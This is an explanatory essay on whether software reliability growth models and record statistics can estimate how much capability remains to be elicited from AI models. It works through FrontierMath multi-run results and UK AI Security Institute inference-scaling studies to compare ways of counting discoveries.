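# What counts as a discovery when AI capability elicitation yields graded score gains

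## How fault-counting models estimate what is left, and what elicitation produces instead

Software reliability growth models estimate how many defects remain in a program from the times at which testers found the earlier ones. Engineers have used these statistical curves since the early 1970s to help decide when a program is fit for release. Capability elicitation, a much newer practice, tries to find out how well a trained AI model can perform by using better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training (fine-tuning). People doing this work face a decision much like the software tester's. After considerable effort, their results have improved but the gains are slowing, and they want to know how much is left to find.

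Software reliability growth models work from a list of discoveries. What counts as a discovery is fairly clear in software, where it means finding a bug. It is less clear in elicitation, which produces several results that could count: higher scores, tasks that the AI model newly solves, and occasionally a kind of technique that nobody had tried. The choice among them changes the curve, and with it the estimate of what remains. No published study seems to have fitted these models to elicitation data under competing definitions of a discovery, so much of the case for each definition has to rest on reasoning and constructed numbers.

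### Why anyone wants to know what is left

A fault is a defect in a program: an incorrect step, process or data definition, in the standard engineering terminology that Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, follows. A failure is the wrong behaviour that somebody observes when the running program hits the fault. Faults can lie dormant for a long time, and a single fault can cause many failures before anyone tracks it down. A tester who wants to count faults therefore has to strike out the repeats. (Engineers do argue about where one fault ends and the next begins, but they manage to count.)

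Testers cannot check everything, so they need an estimate of how many faults remain to decide when to stop. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, point out that any non-trivial program has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, and that an input that works can differ from one that fails by a single bit. Stopping too early leaves faults for customers to find, while stopping too late means paying for weeks of testing that finds almost nothing.

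Elicitation has the same structure. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's latent abilities, and lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, scaffolds (software that has the model repeatedly act and revise), and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who skips them may judge a model harmless when a more patient user could draw out much greater capabilities.

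How far to take elicitation depends partly on who that user might be. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts fine-tuning as an elicitation method and ties the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the actors in its threat scenarios. Testing quickly becomes expensive. In an example from *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item takes a million model calls before anyone varies the test conditions, and every new elicitation method adds a condition.

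More effort can also mislead, because elicitation can overfit, producing a method that works on the test questions and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that a group of governments wrote for outside evaluators, warns of this and also warns that default settings can hide capabilities that the model has.

### Three curves

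All three standard models plot a running total of discoveries against effort. Software engineers prefer to measure effort in processor time, because a program can fail only while it is running. Lyu (2002) reports in *Software Reliability Theory* that switching from calendar time to processor time simplified the models and improved their predictions.

Jelinski and Moranda proposed the oldest of the three models in 1972, and it is the easiest to understand. In it, a program starts with N faults, each with the same small chance φ per hour of causing a failure. The program fails at a rate of φN at first, and the rate drops by φ each time the tester finds and removes a fault. Before the i-th find, the rate is φ(N − (i − 1)).

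A hypothetical program has 20 faults and φ = 0.05 per hour, so the first failure arrives after one hour on average. Once ten faults have been removed, the average wait is two hours, and the last fault takes twenty hours on average. A tester who doesn't know N can estimate it by reasoning backwards from the waits. If the average wait has doubled after ten faults have been removed, about half the faults are gone and about ten are left. In practice, a computer searches for the N and φ that make the whole series of waits most probable. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, lists N as a known quantity, whereas the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) treats it as fixed but unknown, which matches the tester's situation.

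Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, offered what amounts to a smooth version of the staircase. Write m(t) for the number of faults one expects to have found after effort t, and a for the number one would expect to find with unlimited effort. Finds come at a rate proportional to what is left:

dm/dt = b(a − m)

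With nothing found at the start, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

and the remainder is a − m(t) = a·e^(−bt). The remainder shrinks by the same proportion in every hour of testing, and halves every (ln 2)/b hours. The total a is the curve's ceiling, the level it approaches and never quite reaches. It is an average here and not a head count. The actual number of finds scatters around m(t) following a Poisson distribution, the usual description of independent events such as calls arriving at a switchboard.

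Musa and Ackerman apply an equivalent form of this model to a system test. The testers had seen 98 distinct failures in 11.03 hours of processor time, and the fitted model estimated an eventual total of 105, with 95% limits of 101 and 115. Their output implies a b of about 0.247 per hour. Since e^(−0.247 × 11.03) is about 0.066, and 105 × 0.066 is about 7, roughly seven faults remained, with a range of three to seventeen at the 95% limits. About half of the seven should turn up in the next 2.8 hours of testing, and half of the rest in the 2.8 hours after that. A manager can weigh that testing time against the harm that seven faults might do.

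Equal faults are a convenience, of course. Some faults sit in code that every user runs daily, and others need a leap year and an empty file. As Sommerville (2008), in *Reliability growth models*, explains, testers are likely to meet the common faults early, and repairing those helps most. The model that Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, introduced builds this in. Each find lowers the failure rate by the same percentage, where in the staircase each find lowers it by the same amount. In symbols the rate is λ₀e^(−θm), where λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ is roughly the fraction by which each find cuts it. Solving for m gives

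m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

A logarithm grows more and more slowly but never levels off, so this model gives no finite number of remaining faults. It can still be used to estimate how many faults the next hundred hours would turn up. After a while, each doubling of effort yields about (ln 2)/θ new faults.

The choice of formula can greatly change the predicted number of remaining faults, as a constructed curve shows. With the same starting rate as the fitted example, about 26 failures an hour, and θ set to 0.019, the Musa–Okumoto curve also reaches 98 faults after 11.03 hours. Doubling the testing time adds about 6 faults on the Goel–Okumoto curve and about 32 on the Musa–Okumoto curve. At ten times the original effort, the Goel–Okumoto curve is still at 105, while the Musa–Okumoto curve has passed 200. The start and end of the original test can't distinguish the two curves, but a full list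 of failure times might well rule one out, because the curves are at 78 and 69 faults halfway through.

Even in software, these curves have a mixed record. The National Research Council considers them of limited use for prediction at best, mainly because repairs introduce new defects and reliability does not grow steadily. Lyu reviews many complaints that the Jelinski–Moranda model's estimated total is sometimes barely above the number of faults already found and sometimes infinite. Infinite estimates tend to appear when the rate of discovery has not clearly begun to slow, because a cumulative count that rises in a straight line is compatible with any high enough total.

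Lyu shows that the exponential curve is a first approximation to what any finite set of independent faults would produce, whatever their individual rates, which partly explains why it fits so often. But common faults tend to be removed first, so the faults still in the program are rarer than average. An equal-fault curve with the right total and the right average rate will therefore underestimate how many remain, which is a worse error than overestimating for someone deciding whether to stop testing.

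### What the curves need from their data

Each of these models takes as input a list of discovery times or of counts per interval. In one of Lyu's sample tables, testers see four failures in each of the first two eight-hour periods and only one in each of the last three, for a total of 24 in 72 hours. Each failure adds exactly one to the count, so every entry is a whole number.

That simple table depends on several assumptions. The events have to be separate. In the basic models, no two failures happen at the same instant, so the running total rises one step at a time. The tester also needs a rule for telling events apart, to decide whether Tuesday's crash came from a new fault or the same one as Monday's. Musa and Ackerman therefore want the definition of a significant failure settled before measurement begins. The tester also usually removes each fault on finding it.

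The last of these, removing faults, is not strictly necessary if the tester can recognise repeat failures. If nobody repairs anything, the program keeps failing at a constant rate, and a plot of all failures is a straight line that gives no information about how many faults remain. But if the tester leaves out the repeats, the count of *new* faults slows down just as it would with repairs. Lyu allows this when a repair comes late, as do Musa and Ackerman. The estimate then depends on having a good rule for telling events apart, instead of on removal.

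Karanta lists two further standard assumptions, that people use the program in the same way throughout and that failures from one fault do not affect the timing of failures from another. Lyu concedes that a fault can block access to code that holds other faults, but treats this as a secondary effect that the modeller can ignore. He has some evidence for the wider claim of independence, since Musa's 1979 study of failure data from 15 projects found no significant correlations.

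### What elicitation yields instead

Elicitation produces three kinds of result, none of which behaves quite like a fault. A test score can rise. The AI model can solve a particular test task for the first time during elicitation (a newly solved task). Or the evaluator can find a new technique family, a group of methods that can be treated as a single kind, such as everything that gives the model web search. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes different procedures as exposing different "fractions" of a model's latent behaviour. This description makes the fault curves attractive because a fraction implies a whole, and the ceiling *a* would be the size of that whole.

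A capability stays in the model after somebody has found it, and the same method will usually bring it out again on the next run. The curves can tolerate repeats, but the evaluator has to recognise them. Repeated tasks are easy to recognise because each task has a number in the test file, so a second solution to task 41 is not a new discovery. Technique families take judgement, such as deciding whether a search engine belongs to the same family as a folder of downloaded documents. Score rises have nothing to identify them, so the evaluator can't tell whether a three-point gain in June is the same three points that another method gained in May.

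Evaluators also keep what works, and here I think the analogy is under more strain.

Removing one bug leaves the others roughly as they were, whereas a successful elicitation method becomes part of the setup for the next round, and later methods build on it. For example, advice on how to debug a program does little for a model that cannot run programs, but may help a lot once the evaluator has given it a command line. Lyu treats one fault blocking the way to others as a secondary effect, but it could easily be a primary effect in elicitation. In the three curves, each find leaves fewer faults and makes the next find slower. In elicitation, a find can make the next one come sooner, at least for a time, and the discovery curve would then bend upwards before it flattens. Karanta describes a software reliability formula with this shape, an S-shaped variant of the Goel–Okumoto model, m(t) = N[1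 − (1 + βt)e^(−βt)], which its inventors justified by testers getting better at their job.

Score rises also differ in size, but a curve that adds one for each rise counts half a point from a reworded instruction the same as twelve points from a new tool. Software testers face a milder form of this problem because some failures are catastrophic and others trivial. They can sort failures into severity classes and analyse each class separately, but this leaves less data for each class. Musa and Ackerman suggest applying the method to components of at least 5,000 lines with about five faults per thousand lines, or about 25 faults. A few weeks of elicitation might produce only a dozen score rises, two or three of them large.

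A single run can also produce several results. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of 100 tasks. The evaluator gives it web search and the score rises to 52, because the model solves 15 new tasks and fails 3 that it used to solve. The run produced one score rise of 12 points, 15 newly solved tasks and one new technique family. It also produced three losses, which a running total that can only go up cannot record. Lyu notes that a more general model, the compound Poisson process, drops the ban on simultaneous events, so they can arrive in batches. That model can handle the 15 new tasks, but someone still has to choose tasks as the unit to count.

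Two smaller mismatches concern the testing itself. First, the software curves extrapolate from steady use of the program, whereas elicitation consists of changing how the model is used, so an hour of rewording prompts is hardly the same unit of effort as an hour of fine-tuning. Second, the National Research Council describes software as deterministic, in that the same inputs give the same result every time, but an AI model usually generates its words partly at random. It may fail tomorrow at a task it solves today under identical conditions, so some apparent discoveries will be luck.

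Researchers have applied software reliability theory to language models, but to assess dependability rather than to estimate how many faults remain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. This estimate applies to a known pattern of use and doesn't require a list of discoveries.

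A discovery curve requires an event definition, a rule for which elicitation results count as one discovery. The data may already exist, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine their methods over successive runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An analyst could use such a record to count newly solved tasks, which are already individually identified. Other options are to count each rise in the best score so far, or to count each new technique family, on the view that a new way of working is the closest thing to an underlying cause. The analyst could also fit a curve to the score itself, which would give a ceiling in points rather than a total number of discoveries.

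## Counting each newly solved task as a discovery

A newly solved task is the elicitation result that looks most like a newly found software fault. The model's answer either passes the check or fails it, and repeat solves are easy to exclude. The analyst also knows the maximum count in advance, which is 290 for a set of 290 problems, whereas a software tester has to estimate N, the starting number of faults.

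That bound removes the worst results of curve fitting, because no estimate can exceed the number of tasks in the test file, even if the fitted curve grows without limit, as a Musa–Okumoto curve does. The evaluator can also read the tasks that the model hasn't solved, whereas a software tester can't inspect faults that nobody has found. If most of the unsolved tasks are in topology, for example, the evaluator can pick ten of them and try harder to get the model to solve them.

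The exponential curve also fits this case more naturally than one might expect. Suppose the elicitation method stays fixed, attempts are independent, and task i has a probability pᵢ of success on any one attempt. After n attempts, the expected number of tasks solved at least once is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If K tasks share the same probability p and the rest have probability zero, the sum becomes K(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). This is the Goel–Okumoto curve, with ceiling a = K and rate b = −ln(1 − p). Real tasks have different probabilities, so the real curve is a mix of exponentials that rises quickly while the easy tasks are being solved and then slows down. Its ceiling is the number of tasks with a nonzero probability. Dividing that ceiling by the number of tasks in the test gives the model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve at all.

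Counting newly solved tasks requires a check that a model can't pass by luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of answering any given question correctly at least once in 16 attempts, so the count would soon include every question without measuring capability.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

The fullest worked example comes from FrontierMath, a collection of original math problems that the research group Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. A computer checks the answers, which are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions, so guessing almost never works. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the results of running OpenAI's GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. These runs provide the data a software reliability model would need, though the study doesn't use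 one.

The test had 290 private problems in three tiers of difficulty, and each attempt could use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A single run solved 85 problems, or 29%. The number solved by at least one run rose to 101 with two runs, 114 with four, 123 with eight, 130 with sixteen, and 134, or 46%, with all thirty-two.

Some earlier evidence had suggested that the number of tasks solved at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs. Every doubling would then add the same gain, and enough runs would eventually solve the whole test. GPT-5's gains instead shrank with each doubling, from 5.4 percentage points to 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5, an average drop of about one point each time. If that continued, going from 32 runs to 64 would add another half a point, and further runs would add nothing. Epoch AI allowed for the gains to continue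 somewhat longer and guessed that the total would level off below 50%.

Neither of the standard software curves would have accurately predicted the 134 problems GPT-5 solved across 32 runs, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose an analyst had stopped after four runs, taken the first run's 85 problems as the starting point and fitted an exponential curve to the additions. That curve would have levelled off at about 119 problems, which GPT-5 had already passed after eight runs. A curve that gains the same amount with every doubling of runs, as the Musa–Okumoto curve eventually does, would have predicted about 158 problems after 32 runs. The exponential curve comes out too low because the easy problems tend to be solved first, just as easy software faults tend to be found first.

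Epoch AI says it cannot rule out very slow growth without a ceiling, but such growth would hardly matter in practice. If every further doubling of the number of runs added four solved problems, as the last one did, GPT-5 would need another 39 doublings, or roughly 18 trillion runs, to solve the whole test.

The group then tested the flat end of the curve directly. It drew ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed, which suggests that GPT-5 would not have solved many more problems soon after the 32nd run. But ten is a small sample of the 125 problems that no model had solved. If GPT-5 could have solved 30 of those with another 100 attempts, a random ten would still have missed all 30 about 6% of the time. The draw also left out 31 problems that GPT-5 had failed but some other model had solved, where GPT-5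 probably had its best chance of a late success.

Nor can any number of failures separate a probability of zero from a small one. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. Epoch AI would still call that problem within reach. (There was a mishap as well. A bug meant that the runs used GPT-5's medium reasoning setting instead of the high one, and the group concedes that the ceiling for the high setting could be a few points higher.)

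The extra runs didn't change the model or the method. The expected score on a single run is the sum of the pᵢ divided by the number of tasks, so it doesn't depend on n. GPT-5 would average about 29% per run however many runs it gets. Yet the repeated runs solved 49 problems beyond the first 85, and an analyst who tracked only the mean score would have recorded none of them.

Whether those 49 matter depends on who is using the model. Someone trying to break into a computer system can try many attacks and will notice when one works, so a single success may be enough. For a user who has to trust the first answer, the relevant figure is the 29%.

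### Pooling the runs, and a guess at 70%

Epoch AI next combined GPT-5's runs with all the others it had accumulated: 52 runs of various models from its public results, 16 of ChatGPT Agent (an OpenAI system that can search the web), 20 of o4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model), one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and six miscellaneous runs. All 127 runs together had solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, or 57%.

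The six groups of runs overlapped heavily. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, with 14 problems that no other group solved. Epoch AI attributes this to ChatGPT Agent being the only system in the pool with web search, since some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure published results.

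Those 14 problems illustrate why the ceiling of a fitted curve applies only to a particular model and method. Repeating a method can only solve tasks whose pᵢ is already above zero under that method. A new tool can raise pᵢ above zero for some of the others, and the 32-run curve could not have predicted how many. The 14 problems don't isolate the effect of web search, though, because ChatGPT Agent also differed from GPT-5 in other ways, and Epoch AI had no runs of the same system with search switched off.

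To guess the eventual pooled total, Epoch AI extrapolated ChatGPT Agent's results in the same way as GPT-5's. ChatGPT Agent had solved 80, 99, 117, 130 and 142 problems with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs. Its gains per doubling also shrank by about a percentage point each time, which left about 6 points still to come. Adding those 6 points and a rounded-up 1 for GPT-5 to the 57% already solved gives 64%, assuming the two systems' future solutions would not overlap. The remaining models had no such series to extrapolate, so Epoch AI assumed that they would add as much as ChatGPT Agent, again without overlap, which brought the total to 70%.

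This estimate is guesswork, as the group acknowledges. Assuming no overlap raises the figure, which is the safe direction for an upper limit. But the last 6 points account for models whose rate of discovery nobody had measured, and the whole calculation assumes the methods stay the same.

### Newer models, and a corrected test

Newer models soon solved more. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the same three tiers, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives 87% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second figure is far above the guessed cap but doesn't refute it, because the cap was only about the models that existed in October 2025. Testing it would mean running those models many more times.

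Corrections to the test do cast doubt on the cap. Fable 5's score comes from the corrected version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revision of 12 June 2026 corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed five more. All scores were higher on the new version. In its October study, Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of problems, but the audit found errors in 42% of the whole benchmark.

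If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer fails the check, so pᵢ is close to zero for every model, however able, and the problem stays on the unsolved list permanently. Some of the 125 unsolved problems were very likely of this kind, in which case the curve flattened partly because of errors in the answer key. The analyst knows the size of the test in advance but not how many of its tasks anyone could solve. Like the tester, the analyst therefore has to estimate N, though the size of the test sets a firm upper limit.

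Results on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, show that counting newly solved problems can reveal progress the score misses, but also that fewer problems remain to be counted as models solve more of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 private problems. Together they solved eight, though the score was the same for both runs. Later, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving 15 problems in one run, against a previous best of nine. Earlier models had between them already solved 11 of those 15, so the record rose by six problems but only four were new. The run also failed two problems that some earlier model had solved.

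Models had solved 20 of the 48 problems by the time of GPT-5.4. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September 2026. Astra itself scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems left in the corrected tier, but models had now solved every problem at least once.

Nothing remains to be discovered on Tier 4 under this event definition, but that doesn't mean nobody can get more out of Astra. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set five AI systems to work on 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Astra therefore has no tasks left on Tier 4 but 66 left on this list. The definition is convenient because it limits how many discoveries can remain, but that limit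 depends on the list, so an estimate of remaining capability can cover only the tasks that somebody thought to include.

A correct answer also may not demonstrate the ability a problem was meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed. The solution is a real discovery about what the model can do with a web search, but it is worth less as a discovery about mathematical reasoning. Counting newly solved tasks gives it the same weight as any other solution.

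### Steadier success on tasks already solved

The main objection to counting newly solved tasks is that much improvement consists of succeeding more often on tasks that models have already solved. Epoch AI proposed checking, once a model reached 70%, how much of the gain came from problems that other models had already solved at least once. If all of it did, Epoch AI would call the progress purely improved reliability.

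In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model solves 30 tasks 80% of the time, another 20 tasks 5% of the time, and the rest never, so its average score is 25. An evaluator finds a prompt that makes the model check its work, and the model now solves the 30 easier tasks every time. The score rises to 31. But the evaluator had already counted all 30 as solved after a few dozen attempts with the old prompt, so the count of newly solved tasks doesn't change. A company that wants to hand those tasks over to the model might consider the improved reliability the most valuable finding of the evaluation.

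With few attempts, the count can instead include tasks solved by chance. If the evaluator runs the old prompt a second time, with nothing changed, about six tasks that failed the first time will succeed. GPT-5's second run likewise solved 16 problems that its first run had not. If Epoch AI had used a new but useless prompt for that run, it could have credited the prompt with 16 discoveries. An event definition for newly solved tasks therefore has to state how many attempts each round gets and how many must succeed.

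McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use such a rule in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic large token budgets on five benchmarks, and added existing results from ten models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. A model "unlocks" a task only if it solves it in at least two independent attempts, a threshold intended to exclude lucky successes.

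The paper is a little unclear about how many attempts the two required successes are out of. In one caption the rule is two of five, but the appendix pools all of a model's attempts at a task. On the five main benchmarks there were ten, because the researchers ran five in which the model learned whether its answers were right and five in which it didn't. The difference matters because a task that the model solves one time in ten has a 41% chance of counting if one success in five is enough, an 8% chance if the rule is two in five, and a 26% chance if it is two in ten. Epoch AI's once-in-a-thousand problem would pass the two-in-five rule in about one of every 100,000 sets of five attempts, so the two groups mean quite different things by a task within reach.

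With the rule in place, McFadyen and colleagues split the progress from older to newer models into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks unlocked. *Consistency*, which they call reliability, is the share of attempts that succeed on unlocked tasks. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens that a successful attempt uses. For each part they fitted a regression of roughly this form:

outcome = α + β₁g + β₂d + β₃gd + error

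The variable g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. The variable d is how often models typically solve the task, so a high d means an easy task. The coefficient β₁ gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. For efficiency, the outcome is the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so a negative β₁ means newer models use fewer tokens.

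| Benchmark | Reach | Consistency | Tokens per success (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks | +0.488 | +0.218 | −0.599 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +0.248 | +0.146 | −0.174 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.035 | +0.102 | −0.092 |
| FrontierMath (12 public problems) | +0.631 | +0.605 | −0.165 (n.s.) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +0.188 | +0.223 | +0.030 (n.s.) |
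| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | +0.097 | +0.009 (n.s.) | −0.294 |

*"n.s." marks coefficients that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

On the cybersecurity tasks, the newest model unlocks about 49 percentage points more of the tasks than the oldest, succeeds about 22 points more often on the tasks it has unlocked, and needs roughly a quarter as many tokens. A count of newly solved tasks would capture much of that progress. SWE-Bench Pro supports the objection better, because the share of tasks unlocked rose by 3.5 points there, while the success rate on unlocked tasks rose by 10.

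Counting newly solved tasks misses gains in consistency. A model that has unlocked 70 of 100 tasks and succeeds on 75% of its attempts at them would have an average score of 52.5. Applying both SWE-Bench Pro gains would raise that average by about ten points, to 62.6, while an analyst who counts new tasks would record three or four discoveries. Without the gain in consistency, those new tasks would have added only 2.6 points.

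The interaction term β₃ complicates the objection somewhat. A negative value means that the gains are concentrated on harder tasks. For reach, β₃ is clearly negative on the cybersecurity tasks (−0.760), FrontierMath (−0.779) and TerminalBench (−0.383). For consistency, it is clearly negative on the cybersecurity tasks (−0.977) and FrontierMath (−1.424). So on some tests, success is becoming steadier on the same tasks that models are only just beginning to solve. The first solve of a hard task may be an early sign that models will later solve it consistently, and Epoch AI interprets it this way too.

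The FrontierMath and HealthBench rows deserve little weight. The FrontierMath coefficients are the largest in the table, but they come from twelve public problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training. HealthBench grades answers on a scale, so the researchers had to choose a pass mark and used the median score, 0.38. A HealthBench task therefore counts as "solved" if the answer scored in the upper half, and a different pass mark would have produced a different list of discoveries.

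The more serious limitation here is that the analysis compares generations of models, not rounds of elicitation on one model. A better prompt may not improve the same things as another few months of training. For example, web search might mostly add reach, while an instruction to double-check might mostly add consistency. No comparable split seems to exist for successive rounds of elicitation on a single model, so the share of elicitation gains that this event definition misses is unknown.

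Evaluators could keep the count and also track consistency, as a success rate on the tasks already solved. McFadyen and colleagues recommend something like this when they ask evaluators to report whether gains come from new tasks, steadier success or lower cost. The success rate would also show losses. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

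### Tasks that only long attempts solve

So far, more effort has mostly meant more attempts, but it can also mean longer ones, and models solve some tasks only with longer attempts. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when the budget for each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If the suite was close in size to the 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used, that is about six tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have listed these tasks as beyond the models.

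The late solves were not especially expensive. At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost around $10 on average, and every attempt cost less than $60. AISI cautions that the result covers only cybersecurity and that it ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

Counting tasks makes such finds easier to see than an average score does. If a model solves each of those late tasks in one attempt out of five, the average score rises by 1.6 points, which could be noise, but the number of tasks solved at least once rises by 8% of the test, and the evaluator can look up which tasks they are. A strict two-in-five rule would count none of them. The rule reduces the number of tasks counted because of luck, but it also hides the first signs of a rare ability, so someone worried about dangerous capabilities may prefer to accept some lucky successes.

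Late solves also break the Goel–Okumoto model's assumption that every remaining fault has some chance of turning up in the next hour. AISI's later work found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Below some minimum budget like this, a model has practically no chance of success, however many attempts it gets. A discovery curve plotted against tokens can therefore flatten simply because the test has few tasks of the next length up, then climb again once the budget is large enough for longer ones.

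The GPT-5 study's ceiling of just under 50% applies only to attempts of up to a million tokens. GPT-5 never reached that limit, so raising it alone would probably have changed nothing. But when McFadyen and colleagues prompted models to keep refining their answers or try another approach, average scores on their twelve FrontierMath problems rose by about 12 points between one million and ten million tokens.

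AISI now plans to set "minimum informative budgets" for its tests by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. This is close to a rule of adding compute until the model solves no new tasks. It should work as long as the test still has harder and longer tasks left to solve. On a test like Tier 4, reach will stop rising because the problems have run out, even if the model could solve harder ones with more compute.

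## Counting each rise in the best score as a discovery

The best score so far can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it succeeds more often on old ones. Counting each rise as a discovery therefore includes gains in consistency that a count of newly solved tasks misses. For example, the hypothetical prompt that made a model check its work counts as one discovery under this rule.

The rule is also easy to apply. It needs one number per attempt, so it works on any benchmark, including those like HealthBench that have no natural pass mark. Evaluators usually log their best score anyway, and each rise marks a point where their effort seems to have worked. Machine learning researchers often think this way already. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle, under which a researcher cares only whether a new model beats the previous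 best.

A record is a score higher than every earlier score in the series. An analyst can count every record, or only those that beat the previous best by some minimum, such as three points.

### How many records luck produces

Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts and none is better than another except by luck, so that the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The first score is a record by default. The second has an even chance of beating it. In general, the highest of the first k scores is equally likely to sit in any of the k positions, so attempt k is a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records is

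1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

which comes to 2.93 for 10 attempts, 5.19 for 100 and 7.49 for 1,000.

*Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021) credits Chandler with the first study of such records and Rényi with independently laying the foundations of a more theoretical treatment. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), Glick checked the formula against 65 years of monthly rainfall totals in Vancouver. For each calendar month, he counted record highs and record lows, reading the years both forwards and backwards. The resulting 48 sequences averaged 4.77 records each, and the formula gives 4.76. When he asked people to guess the number of records, they usually guessed too high.

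The argument doesn't depend on the values of the scores. If one model's scores vary between 40 and 45 and another's between 40 and 90, each should produce about five records in 100 attempts. The number of records therefore doesn't measure how much higher the scores could go. It is also noisy. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) derives a variance formula that gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 records for 100 attempts.

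Because the expected number of records grows logarithmically with the number of attempts, the discovery curve looks like a Musa–Okumoto curve with θ close to 1, which has no ceiling. Such a curve would correctly predict about 2.3 more records between the 100th attempt and the 1,000th, but those records could add thirty points or a third of a point. A Goel–Okumoto curve doesn't even predict the count correctly. If it is drawn through the expected counts at 10 and 20 attempts, it levels off at 3.8 records, leaving only 0.2 to come after the 20th attempt, whereas the next 80 attempts actually bring 1.6 on average.

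Real benchmark scores come in steps, such as whole points on a test of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, so an attempt can tie the best score without setting a record. Wergen, Volovik and colleagues (2012) calculate the effect in *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics*. If scores on the 100-task test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, their approximation puts the 100th attempt's chance of a record about 23% below the 1/100 for continuous scores. They also show that rounded scores with an upper limit can produce only finitely many records. The 100-task test can't produce more than 101, but that limit comes from the test and is little evidence about the model.

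### When the attempts get better

The natural objection is that later elicitation attempts should be better than earlier ones, because evaluators learn from failures and choose what to try next rather than picking at random. Glick makes the same point about sport, where training and recruitment improve and athletes break records far more often than the formula predicts.

The simplest model of improvement adds a constant amount to the average score with every attempt. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give an exact formula for one case, in which the scatter around the trend follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail). The chance that attempt n is a record is then

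pₙ = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

where c is the gain per attempt divided by the scale of the scatter. With c = 0 the chance is 1/n, as before. With any upward trend, it settles at 1 − e^(−c) and records keep coming at a steady rate. The table applies the formula to hypothetical scores that scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of five points.

| Average change per attempt | Expected records, attempts 1–100 | Expected records, attempts 101–200 |
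|---|---|---|
| −0.4 points | 3.1 | almost none |
| None | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| +0.08 points | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| +0.4 points | 12.3 | 9.5 |

The trend in the bottom row raises the average by about 40 points over 100 attempts and more than doubles the number of records, though a percentage score could not keep rising at that rate for long. The weaker upward trend adds eight points, a gain many evaluators would welcome, but it produces only one extra record, which is well within the usual variation.

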